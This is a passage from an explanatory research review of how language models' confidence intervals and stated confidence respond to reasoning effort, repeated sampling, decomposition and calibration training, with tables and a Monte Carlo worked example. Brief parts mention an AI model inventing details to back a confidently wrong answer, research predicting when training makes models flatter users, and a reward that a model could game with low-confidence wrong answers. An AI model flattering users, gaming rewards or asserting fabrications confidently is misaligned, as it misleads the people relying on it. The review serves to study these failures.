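Combining answers helped each time, but by less than predicted, and by much less on the financial questions. Random variation between answers seems to account for part of the overconfidence, while the rest looks like an error that the answers share and that repetition can't remove. The test is rough because many of these questions have exact answers, while the hypothesis concerns estimates.

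Epstein and colleagues also suggest that reasoning itself creates a tunnel, because a model's possible answers are less spread out when it conditions on a given chain of its own reasoning than when it doesn't. But relevant information, including correct information, reduces uncertainty on average. If a model recalls the right number of households in a city, its interval for the number of piano tuners should narrow a little. Narrowing is a fault only when it exceeds what the reasoning justifies, and measuring the narrowing alone can't show whether it does.

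### Step-by-step prompts

Bahaj and colleagues also compared a plain prompt with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They used GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), and asked for intervals at five nominal levels from 60% to 95%. Average coverage across the levels was:

| Questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain | GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | GPT-4o-mini, plain | GPT-4o-mini, step by step |
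|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports | 6% | 7% | 18% | 20% |
| Medical exams | 48% | 49% | 60% | 67% |
| MMLU | 59% | 58% | 68% | 80% |

Reasoning raised the newer model's coverage substantially on two of the three sets and barely changed the older model's. But higher coverage did not mean better calibration. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o-mini's coverage on MMLU was 81% for requested 60% intervals and 80% for requested 95% intervals, so the intervals were too wide at the 60% level and too narrow at the 95% level. The most likely explanation is that the model solved more of the problems, and an interval around a correct answer contains that answer at any requested level.

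A further round of reasoning made the intervals worse. The researchers showed GPT-4o-mini three of its earlier intervals for a question, presented as answers from a group of people, and asked it to analyse them, give reasons and propose a better one. Average coverage fell from 60% to 51% on the medical questions, from 68% to 59% on MMLU and from 18% to 15% on the financial questions. Taking the full span of the three intervals would have raised coverage on all three sets of questions.

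### Three studies of reasoning effort

Newer models have a reasoning-effort setting, which lets researchers vary the amount of reasoning without rewriting the prompt. Two papers from April 2026, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* and one by Qin and Andriushchenko, used it to test intervals. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) did the same but asked for whole probability distributions.

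| Study | Questions | Request | Models at several effort levels | Effect of more effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues | 178 population statistics | Distribution | OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025) | No consequential change |
| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* | 400 population statistics | 95% interval | Nine, mostly from August to December 2025 | No significant change in pooled coverage |
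| Qin and Andriushchenko | News forecasts, from a set of 1,000 | 90% interval | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025); Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Opus 4.5 rose from 65% to 73%; the others changed by less than 3 points |

The intervals in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* were by far the most overconfident. Coverage, which should have been 95%, ranged from 9% to 44% depending on the model and effort level. It varied much more with the model than with effort. Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% coverage overall, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) had 10%. The other models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek's reasoning model. Across all nine, the differences in coverage between effort levels were small enough that they could be due to chance, although the intervals grew significantly wider relative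 to the estimates as effort increased.

Many of the intervals were in the wrong place as well as too narrow. On questions from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. Models that all tend to guess low would need very wide intervals to include the true values, and a longer chain of reasoning that starts from the same low guess won't correct the error.

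Renda and colleagues varied effort for only one reasoning model. They also compared three ways of asking for a distribution: its parameters directly, five percentiles, or a mean and standard deviation. Neither the effort level nor the way of asking had a consequential effect. However, all three prompts asked the model to reason before answering, so the study has no condition without reasoning. It is also not fully independent of the 2026 study, because both drew questions from the same US health survey and from job data collected by the website Glassdoor.

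Qin and Andriushchenko asked for 90% intervals and gave the models some background on each question. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low effort to 69.7% at medium and 72.6% at high. Its interval score also improved at each step, so wider intervals alone don't explain the higher coverage. GPT-5.1's coverage was 77.1% at low effort, 78.4% at medium and 76.0% at high, and its interval score was the same at high effort as at low.

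The researchers must have scored fewer than all 1,000 questions for Opus 4.5 at low effort, because its exact figure there, 65.36%, can't be a share of 1,000. With only 150 questions, for example, even a 7-point rise could easily be chance. If they had scored all 1,000 at each effort level, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2 points between two levels, so the gain for Opus 4.5 would be real and the changes for the other three models could be noise.

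Comparing questions within one effort setting could mislead someone into thinking that research makes intervals worse. When Qin and Andriushchenko let models search a collection of news articles as often as they liked, coverage fell from about 86% on questions that took the model one round of searching to 65% on those that took five. They attribute this mainly to difficulty, because models search longer when a question is hard.

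### Refusals and missing answers

One possible reason for the conflict is that effort changes which questions a model answers. The extreme case in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* is DeepSeek's reasoning model. At low effort, it ran out of tokens on 89% of the questions before giving an answer, and its median error on the rest was 6%. At high effort, it answered every question, with a median error of 24%. The researchers point out that the questions it answered at low effort were probably the easier ones, so the higher error may not mean that extra effort made the model worse.

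This can hide a real improvement in coverage. Suppose that at low effort a model answers only the easier 80% of the questions, with 45% coverage, and would have had 20% coverage on the rest. High effort raises coverage by 5 points on both groups, and the model now answers every question. Its measured coverage is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% = 45%, the same as before. The wider intervals at higher effort could have the same cause, if models give wider intervals on the harder questions they previously left unanswered.

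Three models appear in both 2026 studies, which allows a check:

| Model | Population statistics: unanswered, low to high effort | Population statistics: median error, low to high effort | News forecasts: coverage, low to high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% to 2% | 24% to 23% | 65% to 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 10% | 80% to 82% | 70% to 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% to 0% | 16% to 21% | 63% to 65% |

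Missing answers may well explain why Gemini 3 Pro got worse on the population statistics, but not why Claude Opus 4.5 was no more accurate at high effort, since it answered nearly every question at every effort level. Claude Opus 4.5 also improved the most on the forecasts, so the effect of effort probably depends partly on the task.

### Kinds of question

The population statistics are hard to reason about. One question asks for the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", a personality trait. The researchers calculated such figures from raw survey data so that models couldn't have read them anywhere. A model can't derive the answer from better-known numbers either. The question also doesn't say where "extremely high" begins, and a model can't work that out by thinking longer. Most of the responses the researchers had to discard were refusals to estimate or requests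 for clarification.

A model usually has more relevant information for a forecast than for a statistic. To predict the silver market's supply deficit for 2025, a model can start from earlier deficits and consider how much they vary from year to year. This would explain why effort helped Claude Opus 4.5 on the forecasts but not on the statistics. Similarly, in the human experiments, breaking a problem down helped people who knew something about the parts.

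The background supplied with the forecasts is a less convincing explanation. In the examples that Qin and Andriushchenko print, it is a single sentence without figures. The sentence for silver says that deficits arise when demand exceeds supply and that they affect prices and availability. Some of the forecasts may also have relied partly on memorized answers. Another example is the question of how much money developed countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035 to help developing countries deal with climate change. Governments settled on $300 billion in November 2024, so a model trained on text from 2025 could reproduce that figure from its training data.

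The type of question can't fully explain these results. OpenAI's models became more accurate with more effort on the population statistics. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% to 37%, and its share of missing answers also fell slightly. On the forecasts, GPT-5.1 gained nothing, so the company whose models benefited from effort differed between the two studies. Accuracy and coverage can change independently, and "high" effort may not mean the same thing at both companies, but no single explanation fits all of the results. Running the same models on both sets of questions, with and without background, and comparing only the questions answered at every effort level would resolve much of the uncertainty.

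Mistakes in the reference answers explain even less of the conflict. The population statistics come from groups of at least 500 people, so sampling error makes the percentages uncertain by up to about 4 points either way, which alone could make a very narrow interval miss. But such errors affect all effort levels alike. If a tenth of the reference answers were badly wrong, a true gain of 7 points in coverage would still show up as a gain of about 6. The Fermi questions have the roughest reference answers, and Epstein and colleagues didn't vary effort.

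### Effort and decomposition

None of the three effort studies compares decomposed estimates with direct ones. A model that reasons for longer may multiply factors, but it may also recall similar quantities, check its units or think of reasons why its first answer could be wrong. These strategies had different effects on overconfidence in the experiments with people.

The prompts in Renda and colleagues' study come closest to varying the kind of reasoning. The percentile prompt includes instructions to list factors that might influence the value, possible biases in the model's knowledge, and alternative scenarios. The prompt for direct parameters is much less detailed and requires only the likely range, the degree of certainty and a reason for the type of distribution. The longer list of considerations made no consequential difference. This is weak evidence about decomposition, because listing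 influences on a quantity isn't the same as calculating the quantity from them.

A proper test would give the same model the same questions under two prompts and have it write roughly the same amount for each. One prompt would ask for factors, each with an interval, and the other for comparisons with similar known quantities. The researchers would also need to record how the model got its final range. A model can multiply the factors' central estimates and then attach a range that looks reasonable, without using the factor intervals, and then the rule for products doesn't apply.

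### Growth that stops

Wider intervals don't always help, as Merrill, Lee and Karger showed in *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026). They gave about 30 models the start of a series of numbers and asked for five percentiles of its later values. In one experiment, the numbers came from simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. The models saw 60 steps of growth and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. Models that were more capable on standard benchmarks tended to do worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and forecast quality. When the series grew linearly before a similar fall, the correlation was +0.61.

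The main problem was in the upper percentiles. More capable models detected the exponential growth and raised their 90th percentile to follow it, while their 10th percentile stayed about the same. After growth stopped, the upper part of their distributions was far above the actual values. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,339 measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962, which they hadn't selected for severe outbreaks. The pattern didn't appear in influenza data, where growth was less explosive.

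The models wrongly assume that growth will continue, much like the growth curve that dominated the AI 2027 forecast. Yet when asked directly about the periods of hyperinflation in another of the tests, they identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty", but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high. Mentioning stabilization did not improve the forecast because the model gave that possibility almost no weight.

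The size of the effect depends partly on the scoring, which uses plain units. A logarithmic scale would penalize the models less for their high upper percentiles. It is also unclear whether reasoning contributes to the effect. The epidemic and real-world experiments kept reasoning to a minimum. In a separate test with a strategy game, the correlation was −0.42 across all models and −0.56 among those that reasoned before answering. But the second group contained different models, so these figures don't compare the same model with and without reasoning.

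### Intervals that models calculate from data

The most recent models whose intervals have been tested are the twelve in *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), all from 2026. They include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions. Each model worked as a data analyst, with a short story about causes and effects, a table of invented data and tools to write and run code. Among other tasks, the models had to estimate how much one variable affects another and give a 95% interval. Every model with a reasoning effort setting ran at high effort, so the results don't show what less reasoning would have done.

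Coverage was below 95% on both exams in the study, and Leban and colleagues call intervals every model's weakest area. GPT-6 Astra was the best at judging whether the data could answer a question, but it came fourth on the harder exam because its intervals were worse than its central estimates.

In one task, the true effect was −0.121, but Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. The eight leading models all missed the true value in each of their three attempts. They had chosen a suitable formula, but some variables in the table were noisy measurements, and the noise made a real relationship look almost flat.

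In 95% of the failed analyses, the model calculated its interval by resampling the data, using a textbook formula for standard errors, or both. These methods measure how much the result would vary with a different sample. Like the single-formula calculations that Draper criticised, they leave out any doubt about the analysis itself. The successful analyses used much the same methods, so the methods work well enough when nothing else is wrong.

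Leban and colleagues report that three quarters of the misses were intervals centred on the truth but too narrow. That description is generous, because they count a central estimate as acceptable if its error, divided by one plus the size of the true effect, is at most 0.25. Fable's estimate was about a seventh of the true effect, yet its error by this measure was only 0.09. When effects are small, many of the "centred" intervals may have been in the wrong place, and an analyst who trusted the central estimate and only widened the range a little would still miss the true effect.

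## Effects of decomposition and longer reasoning on language models' errors and confidence

The spread of a model's answers to a repeated question is easy to obtain and seems a natural basis for an interval. Whether that interval is wide enough depends on how much of the error varies between answers.

### The error that repeated answers share

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi questions from 15 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most models answered each question about 350 times. Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of answers were within a factor of about three of the truth, and 30% to 63% were off by more than a factor of 100.

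On the logarithmic scale, the error of each answer is the sum of the model's average error on that question, which all its answers share, and the difference between that answer and the model's average answer. Suppose a city has 100 piano tuners and a model answers 800, 1,000 and 1,250. The average on this scale is 1,000, so the shared error is a factor of ten, while each answer is within a factor of 1.25 of the average. Averaging the answers removes the differences between them but not the shared error.

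Let *A* be the variance of the shared errors across questions, and *B* the average variance of a model's answers to the same question. Ignoring any overall bias, the expected squared error of the average of *N* answers is *A* + *B*/*N*. For the median model, the shared part made up 90.6% of the variance. If one answer has an expected squared error of 1, the average of thirty has 0.906 + 0.094/30 ≈ 0.909, so thirty answers are equivalent to 1.10 independent ones.

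Averaging thirty answers to each question reduced the average error, measured in orders of magnitude, by 1.7% for the median model and by 5.4% at best. If the answers to each question had been as likely to be too high as too low, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and the median model switched from one to the other at about two million. People also underestimated the large quantities in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment. But this pattern explained only 17% of the shared variance in the models' errors. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction to questions with known answers, it removed the models' overall bias but left the variance of the shared errors about the same.

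Mistakes in the answer key also count as shared errors. The researchers flagged 29 questions on which the models agreed with one another but not with the key. The models were right on all four of the flagged questions whose answers anyone could check. Removing all 29 changed the average shared error by only about 5%, although this method misses mistakes in the key on questions where the models disagreed with one another.

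Combining different models helps a little more. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than groups of copies of one of them. The gain was small because the models tend to make errors in the same direction on the same questions. None of the 4,928 mixtures the researchers tried was significantly better than the most accurate model answering repeatedly.

The shared part varies with the model and the questions. It was 88.7% on Science Olympiad questions from the collection that Epstein and colleagues used. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, it was 19% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and using thirty answers reduced that model's error by 21.7%.

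### Why the spread of answers makes intervals too narrow

An interval calculated from the spread of repeated answers reflects only *B*. With the median model's proportions, the standard deviation of the answers to one question is √0.094, or 31%, of the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve with no overall bias, a 90% interval calculated from that spread contains the truth about 39% of the time. Someone who treated thirty answers as independent measurements would also divide the width by √30, and the resulting interval around the average answer would contain the truth about 8% of the time.

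Actual errors have longer tails than a bell curve, but the gap between the answers' spread and their error is just as clear in the raw figures. In groups of five answers, the upper quartile was typically about 1.6 times the lower quartile, while the median error was a factor of about 70.

The spread can also change greatly without a matching change in accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič had copies of a model debate in groups, with each copy seeing the others' answers and revising its own twice. In other runs, each copy revised its answer without seeing the others, or the researchers raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random.

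| Change | Upper quartile ÷ lower quartile, before | After | Change in average error, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate in groups of five | 1.63 | 1.03 | −0.02 |
| Debate, second set of runs | 1.66 | 1.12 | −0.02 |
| Revision without seeing other answers | 1.66 | 2.67 | −0.03 |
| Temperature raised from 0.4 to 1.0 | 1.26 | 2.74 | −0.005 |

The average error was around 2 orders of magnitude throughout, so all four changes in the last column are tiny. On the logarithmic scale, debate in groups of five copies reduced disagreement by 93% but left the shared part of the error unchanged. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave exactly the same number after debate on at least half of the questions. A user who took that agreement for precision would get an interval of almost zero width. In 22.5% of the groups, a software fault showed some copies wrong versions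 of the others' answers, but excluding those groups didn't change the result.

Disagreement still gives some information about which answers to distrust. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) had models answer each question about an image ten times. The share of answers that matched the most common one separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, whether or not the model reasoned first. Ranking answers by this share can show which intervals should be wider than others, but not how wide to make them.

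After reasoning, the probabilities that the models assigned to the words of their answers were a less reliable guide to whether those answers were right. Welch and colleagues argue that the reasoning already determines the answer by the time the model writes it, so the answer gets a probability near 1 whether or not it is right. In one example, a model measured a 2-inch object as 3 inches, and the probability of "3" rose sharply as its reasoning converged on that number. Epstein and colleagues built their wider intervals from such probabilities, but they asked for answers without reasoning. Their method might produce much narrower intervals if the models reasoned first.

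### Two tests of decomposition with small models

In one direct test of decomposition, Fortuna and Bertalanič had the models list factors and used a calculator to multiply them, which ruled out arithmetic mistakes. Decomposition raised the average error by 0.54 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3.5, and the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Supplying reference figures, such as the world's population and the density of water, increased the error further. The researchers blame the choice of factors and note that a product of several wrong factors can be further off than one wrong guess.

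The order in which the models wrote their responses limits what this result shows. Both prompts included instructions to break the quantity into factors, but under the ordinary prompt the models had to give the final number first and the explanation afterwards. With reasoning modes switched off, they had to give that number before writing down any factors, so their answers were closer to direct estimates. Under the calculator prompt, they had to write the factors first, as a line of numbers without words or units, and only later explain what each number meant. The test therefore compared quick guesses at the whole quantity with quick guesses at its factors. A model that thought about each factor before giving it a value might do better.

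Multiplying the factors also more than doubled the variance of the answers to the same question, as the rule for products would suggest, so an interval based on the spread of those answers would have become wider. In this test, decomposition made the estimates worse but didn't make them look more precise.

The second test had a slightly better result. Each group consisted of five different models, and each model received one of five templates, such as multiplying a chain of factors, finding a lower and an upper bound, or working backwards from the units of the answer. The error fell by 0.10 orders of magnitude, or 4.6%. But this was one of six comparisons, and even if none of the changes had any effect, at least one of six independent tests would pass the usual 5% threshold about 26% of the time. The gain was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.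 One of the templates also had the model compare the target with a single known quantity without listing sub-factors, so even a real gain wouldn't show that decomposition caused it.

A comparison of two versions of the ordinary prompt, both used by six of the models, is more favourable to decomposition. The models' error was 0.20 orders of magnitude lower with the version that asked for a short chain of factors than with the version that asked only for step-by-step reasoning. But the version that asked for factors also included a warning about units and powers of ten, and both versions asked for the answer first.

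These results don't show how the best current models behave, because the researchers tested no frontier models, kept reasoning modes off and limited each response to 1,024 tokens. They name extended reasoning as one of two promising approaches they did not test.

### Studies of stated confidence

Other researchers have tested longer reasoning, but they measured stated confidence instead of intervals. Most asked models for the probability that an answer was right, and the results conflict.

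Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as it reasoned for longer. They used statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which labels many of its findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the labels and had the model guess them. By their measure, the model was 6% overconfident without reasoning and 21.3% when it could reason for up to 384 tokens. On a similar set of expert judgements about what causes cancer, its overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

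"Overconfident" here means that the model overestimated how sure the scientists were; it did not report how sure it was of its own guesses. The reported rise covers only a small part of the tested range, which went up to 24,576 tokens. The model guessed 41.7% of the climate labels correctly without reasoning, 35.7% at 768 tokens, and 41.7% again at the maximum.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models how sure they were of their answers. They varied the reasoning effort of two models from early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. They grouped answers by stated confidence and measured calibration error as the average gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% compared with low effort and reduced calibration error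 by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which contains questions about obscure facts, accuracy barely rose and calibration error grew.

The researchers then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. With more effort, the calibration error on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Because every answer was wrong, the calibration error equals the average stated confidence, so both models became more confident in wrong answers. This comparison leaves out the questions where more reasoning led to the right answer. Averaged over all the test sets, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration.

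Two other studies are more favourable to reasoning. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to find every solution to a problem, such as every timetable without a clash, and compared their stated confidence with the share of solutions they found. With brief reasoning, the models typically found a few solutions and were almost certain they had done well, so the average gap between confidence and the share found was more than 78 percentage points. Long reasoning reduced the gap by at least 18 points for each family of models. The gap fell to single digits for OpenAI's o4-mini but stayed above 56 points for the open models.

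In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions built on the same or similar base models. Each model answered six sets of questions and chose a confidence level for each answer, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On one set of trivia questions, for example, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 8.4 points for the ordinary GLM-4 and 2.9 for its reasoning counterpart, although both answered slightly more than 80% of the questions correctly.

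The tables give identical figures on every measure for the reasoning models QwQ and Qwen3, so one set is probably a copying mistake. This matters because Qwen3 was the only model the researchers tested with reasoning switched on and off, while the others also differed in their training. The remaining models still support the main finding.

| Study | What the stated confidence was about | What the researchers compared | Effect of more reasoning |
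|---|---|---|---|
| Lacombe and colleagues | How sure scientists are of a statement | No reasoning and a short budget | More overconfident |
| Mei and colleagues | The model's own answer | Low and high effort | Better calibrated on science questions, worse on obscure facts |
| Guan and colleagues | A list that should contain every solution | Brief and long reasoning, mostly in different models | Less overconfident |
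| Yoon and colleagues | The model's own answer | Ordinary models and models trained to reason | Better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons |

### When longer reasoning makes confidence worse

Much of the conflict disappears if turning reasoning on has a different effect from extending it. Yoon and colleagues mostly tested turning it on, and Mei and colleagues extending it. The kind of question also matters, because a model can work towards the answer to a science problem but can't work out an obscure date it hasn't memorized.

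In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions and told most of them to answer only if they were sure. Longer reasoning rarely improved accuracy consistently, and several models gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points at higher effort. Of the new mistakes, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort.

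The reasoning sometimes shows how this happens. In one case, gpt-oss-20b was looking for the year a researcher received an award. It started with "maybe in 2005", added invented supporting details and ended with "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people. They also point out that if a fact can't be inferred from anything else, more computation can't add to the information the model already contains about it. But two of the models, Grok-3 mini and a small version of DeepSeek R1, gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned for longer, mostly because they declined to answer more often.

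How a model uses the extra reasoning also seems to matter. Yoon and colleagues credit the improvement to considering alternatives and going back over earlier steps. Calibration got significantly worse when they removed those parts of the reasoning, and prompting models to reason about their own confidence helped only a little. Mei and colleagues showed a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and had it judge the answer. A neutral request made calibration slightly worse on average, while a request to look for flaws improved it for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. The improvements resemble Koriat and colleagues' result that people were better calibrated when they wrote down a reason against their answer.

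Guan and colleagues' tasks most closely resemble the problem of omitted factors, because they test whether a model detects that its list is incomplete. Adding the sentence "Wait, there may be other solutions" after a model's first answer led it to find more solutions. Repeated attempts also helped, because they produced different solutions. Combining 32 attempts by one small model raised the share of timetables it found from 10% to 50%. Averaging repeated Fermi estimates helps much less, because the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction.

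A Fermi estimate requires both recalling numbers and calculating from them. If a model knows the number of households in a city, longer reasoning may help it choose a better formula or notice that it has left out the pianos in schools. But more reasoning about a number it doesn't know, such as how often people tune their pianos, could make it surer without making it more accurate. None of these studies tested tasks that combine recall and calculation.

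### Forecasts built from sub-questions

Some forecasting systems split a question into smaller ones without multiplying the answers. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested this approach on 500 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2025. In the basic version, GPT-5 researched each question on the web and Gemini 3 Pro gave a probability. In the other version, an agent first wrote three to five sub-questions, GPT-5 researched and forecast each one, and Gemini 3 Pro received all of this before answering.

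The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers also split the score into a calibration error and a measure of how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't.

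| | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Separation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without sub-questions | 0.141 | 0.026 | 0.091 |
| With sub-questions | 0.132 | 0.008 | 0.083 |

The whole improvement came from calibration, since the forecasts became slightly worse at separating the two kinds of event. But the version with sub-questions also drew on more research, most of it done two days later, when more news was available. That version did better in 94.4% of random resamples of the 500 questions, so the improvement could still be due to chance.

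A stronger result for decomposition comes from a task with many past outcomes to learn from. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted whether training a language model on a given set of examples would make a certain kind of bad behaviour, such as flattering users, more common. Their system bases its prediction on four numbers: how often that behaviour emerged in earlier training runs, how strongly the examples push towards it, how strongly they push towards bad behaviour in general, and how often the model showed it before training. The four numbers are weighted by a regression fitted to earlier outcomes.

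The researchers then paired each case in which the behaviour emerged with one in which it didn't. In about 80% of pairs, the system gave the higher forecast to the case in which the behaviour emerged, compared with 65% for the best AI model forecasting directly. The system also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when that model had all four numbers in its prompt. The weights given to the numbers therefore seem to matter as well as the numbers themselves. People making a Fermi estimate usually have no record of outcomes from which to learn such weights.

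### Naming the assumption a forecast depends on

If users knew in advance which assumption a model's estimate depends on most, they could check that assumption or give it a wider range. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict which assumption that will be. It defines a crux as a question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion.

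In the main test, a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, forecast the winners of 59 college basketball games. It made nine forecasts for each game from a set of scouting reports. Separately, the model read the same reports and predicted the cruxes of disagreement. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, it predicted that one crux would be whether free throws would be decisive. One actual disagreement was about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

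For each game, the researchers pooled up to 25 predicted and 25 actual cruxes and grouped those that meant roughly the same thing. Only 13.4% of the groups contained both kinds, compared with 39.2% if the labels "predicted" and "actual" were shuffled at random. The share could fall below the random level because the predicted cruxes resembled one another more than they resembled the actual ones. Asking for more specific predictions narrowed the gap by about a third. The gap also appeared with three other families of models and with questions about politics, economics and technology, although for those questions the model that predicted the cruxes hadn't seen the web research behind the forecasts.

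Reber and colleagues also describe CruxBench, a benchmark that scores the crux a model names by how much the price in a prediction market moves when that crux is settled. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a method that chose a moment at random.

Comparing many forecasts found the cruxes much more reliably, but it can't find an assumption that all of them share. If every forecast about an airline's bankruptcy assumes the company has enough cash, its cash position isn't a crux by this definition, even if the assumption is wrong. An interval based on the spread of repeated answers also misses assumptions that all the answers share.

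### Training models to state their confidence

Training can improve stated confidence more directly than prompting. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to give two probabilities, one before reasoning and one after answering. During training, the model attempts each problem several times. The first probability should match the share of attempts that succeed, because the model hasn't yet produced an answer. The second should match whether the answer it then gives is right.

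Suppose three of eight attempts at a problem succeed. The target for the first probability is 37.5% on every attempt. The target for the second is 100% on the three successful attempts and 0% on the other five. The model loses reward in proportion to the squared distance from each target. This is a proper score, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. The model also gets a reward for correct answers, because otherwise it could score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

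Finlay and colleagues report that the method reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error on a set of maths problems by 52.5% compared with the best method that trained a single probability. They also report the lowest calibration error on GPQA and a set of trivia questions, neither of which they had used in training. On SimpleQA, the method was competitive but not the best.

CALIBER trains a model to give a probability and relies on problems whose answers a program can mark as right or wrong, whereas a Fermi estimate needs a range. The interval score also rewards honest reporting, so a similar method might work for intervals, given enough questions with known answers. Such answers would still be hard to obtain for the estimates people most need, because nobody knows the true values yet.

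## Methods for carrying uncertainty through a multi-step estimate

An estimator who has a formula and a range for each factor must still combine them into one final range. Computer simulation does this arithmetic correctly, but any faults in the formula or the factor ranges carry over into the result. Other methods address those faults, usually by widening the final range.

| Method | Fault it repairs | What it assumes |
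|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation | Faulty arithmetic with ranges, and correlations the estimator knows about | The formula, factor ranges and correlations are right |
| Interval arithmetic and probability bounds | Treating factors as independent without evidence | The formula and factor ranges are right |
| A second decomposition | A wrong or incomplete formula | The two formulas don't share the same fault |
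| Correction from a track record | Ranges that are regularly too narrow, for any reason | New questions resemble the old ones |

### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation finds the final range by trying many random combinations of factor values. Many laboratories calculate their uncertainties from an international guide known as the GUM. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a supplement to the GUM from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, sets out the simulation procedure. For the piano tuners, it works like this:

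1. Give each factor a probability distribution. A 90% interval of ×/÷ 2 becomes a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.301 / 1.645 = 0.183.
2. Choose the number of trials. OIML recommends at least 10,000 / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the nominal level. For a 90% interval, that is 100,000.
3. Draw a random value for each factor. For the share of households with a piano, draw a number *z* from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and calculate 5% × 10<sup>0.183*z*</sup>.
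4. Put the values into the formula and record the result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every trial, then sort the results from lowest to highest.
6. Read off the interval. With 100,000 results, the 90% interval runs from the 5,000th to the 95,000th.

In one trial, the four random numbers might be 0.5, −1.0, 0.8 and 0.3. They give 1.24 million households, 3.3% of them with a piano, 0.70 tunings per piano and 861 tunings per tuner, so the estimate for that trial is 33 tuners.

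A rough estimate needs far fewer trials than laboratory work does. With 1,000 trials, each end of the tuner range typically shifts by about 4% by chance. For these four factors, the simulation gives the same range as the rule for products, 13 to 109 tuners. Simulation becomes worthwhile when that rule doesn't apply, for example if the formula adds school pianos to household pianos before dividing, or if a share might otherwise exceed 100%.

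The choice of distribution can shift the result. If someone knows only a lower and an upper limit, OIML recommends giving every value between them the same probability. Doing this for a share between 2.5% and 10% would move its median from 5% to 6.25%. It would also rule out values beyond the limits, although a 90% interval should miss the true value one time in ten.

OIML also allows laboratories to report the shortest interval that contains the required share of the results. For the tuners, that interval is about 7 to 87, with nearly 10% of the probability above it and less than 1% below. An estimator judged by the interval score should keep the 5th and 95th percentiles.

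The formula and the distributions determine the answer, so running more trials only reduces sampling noise. It can't correct an omission in the formula, such as leaving out the schools.

### Drawing correlated factors

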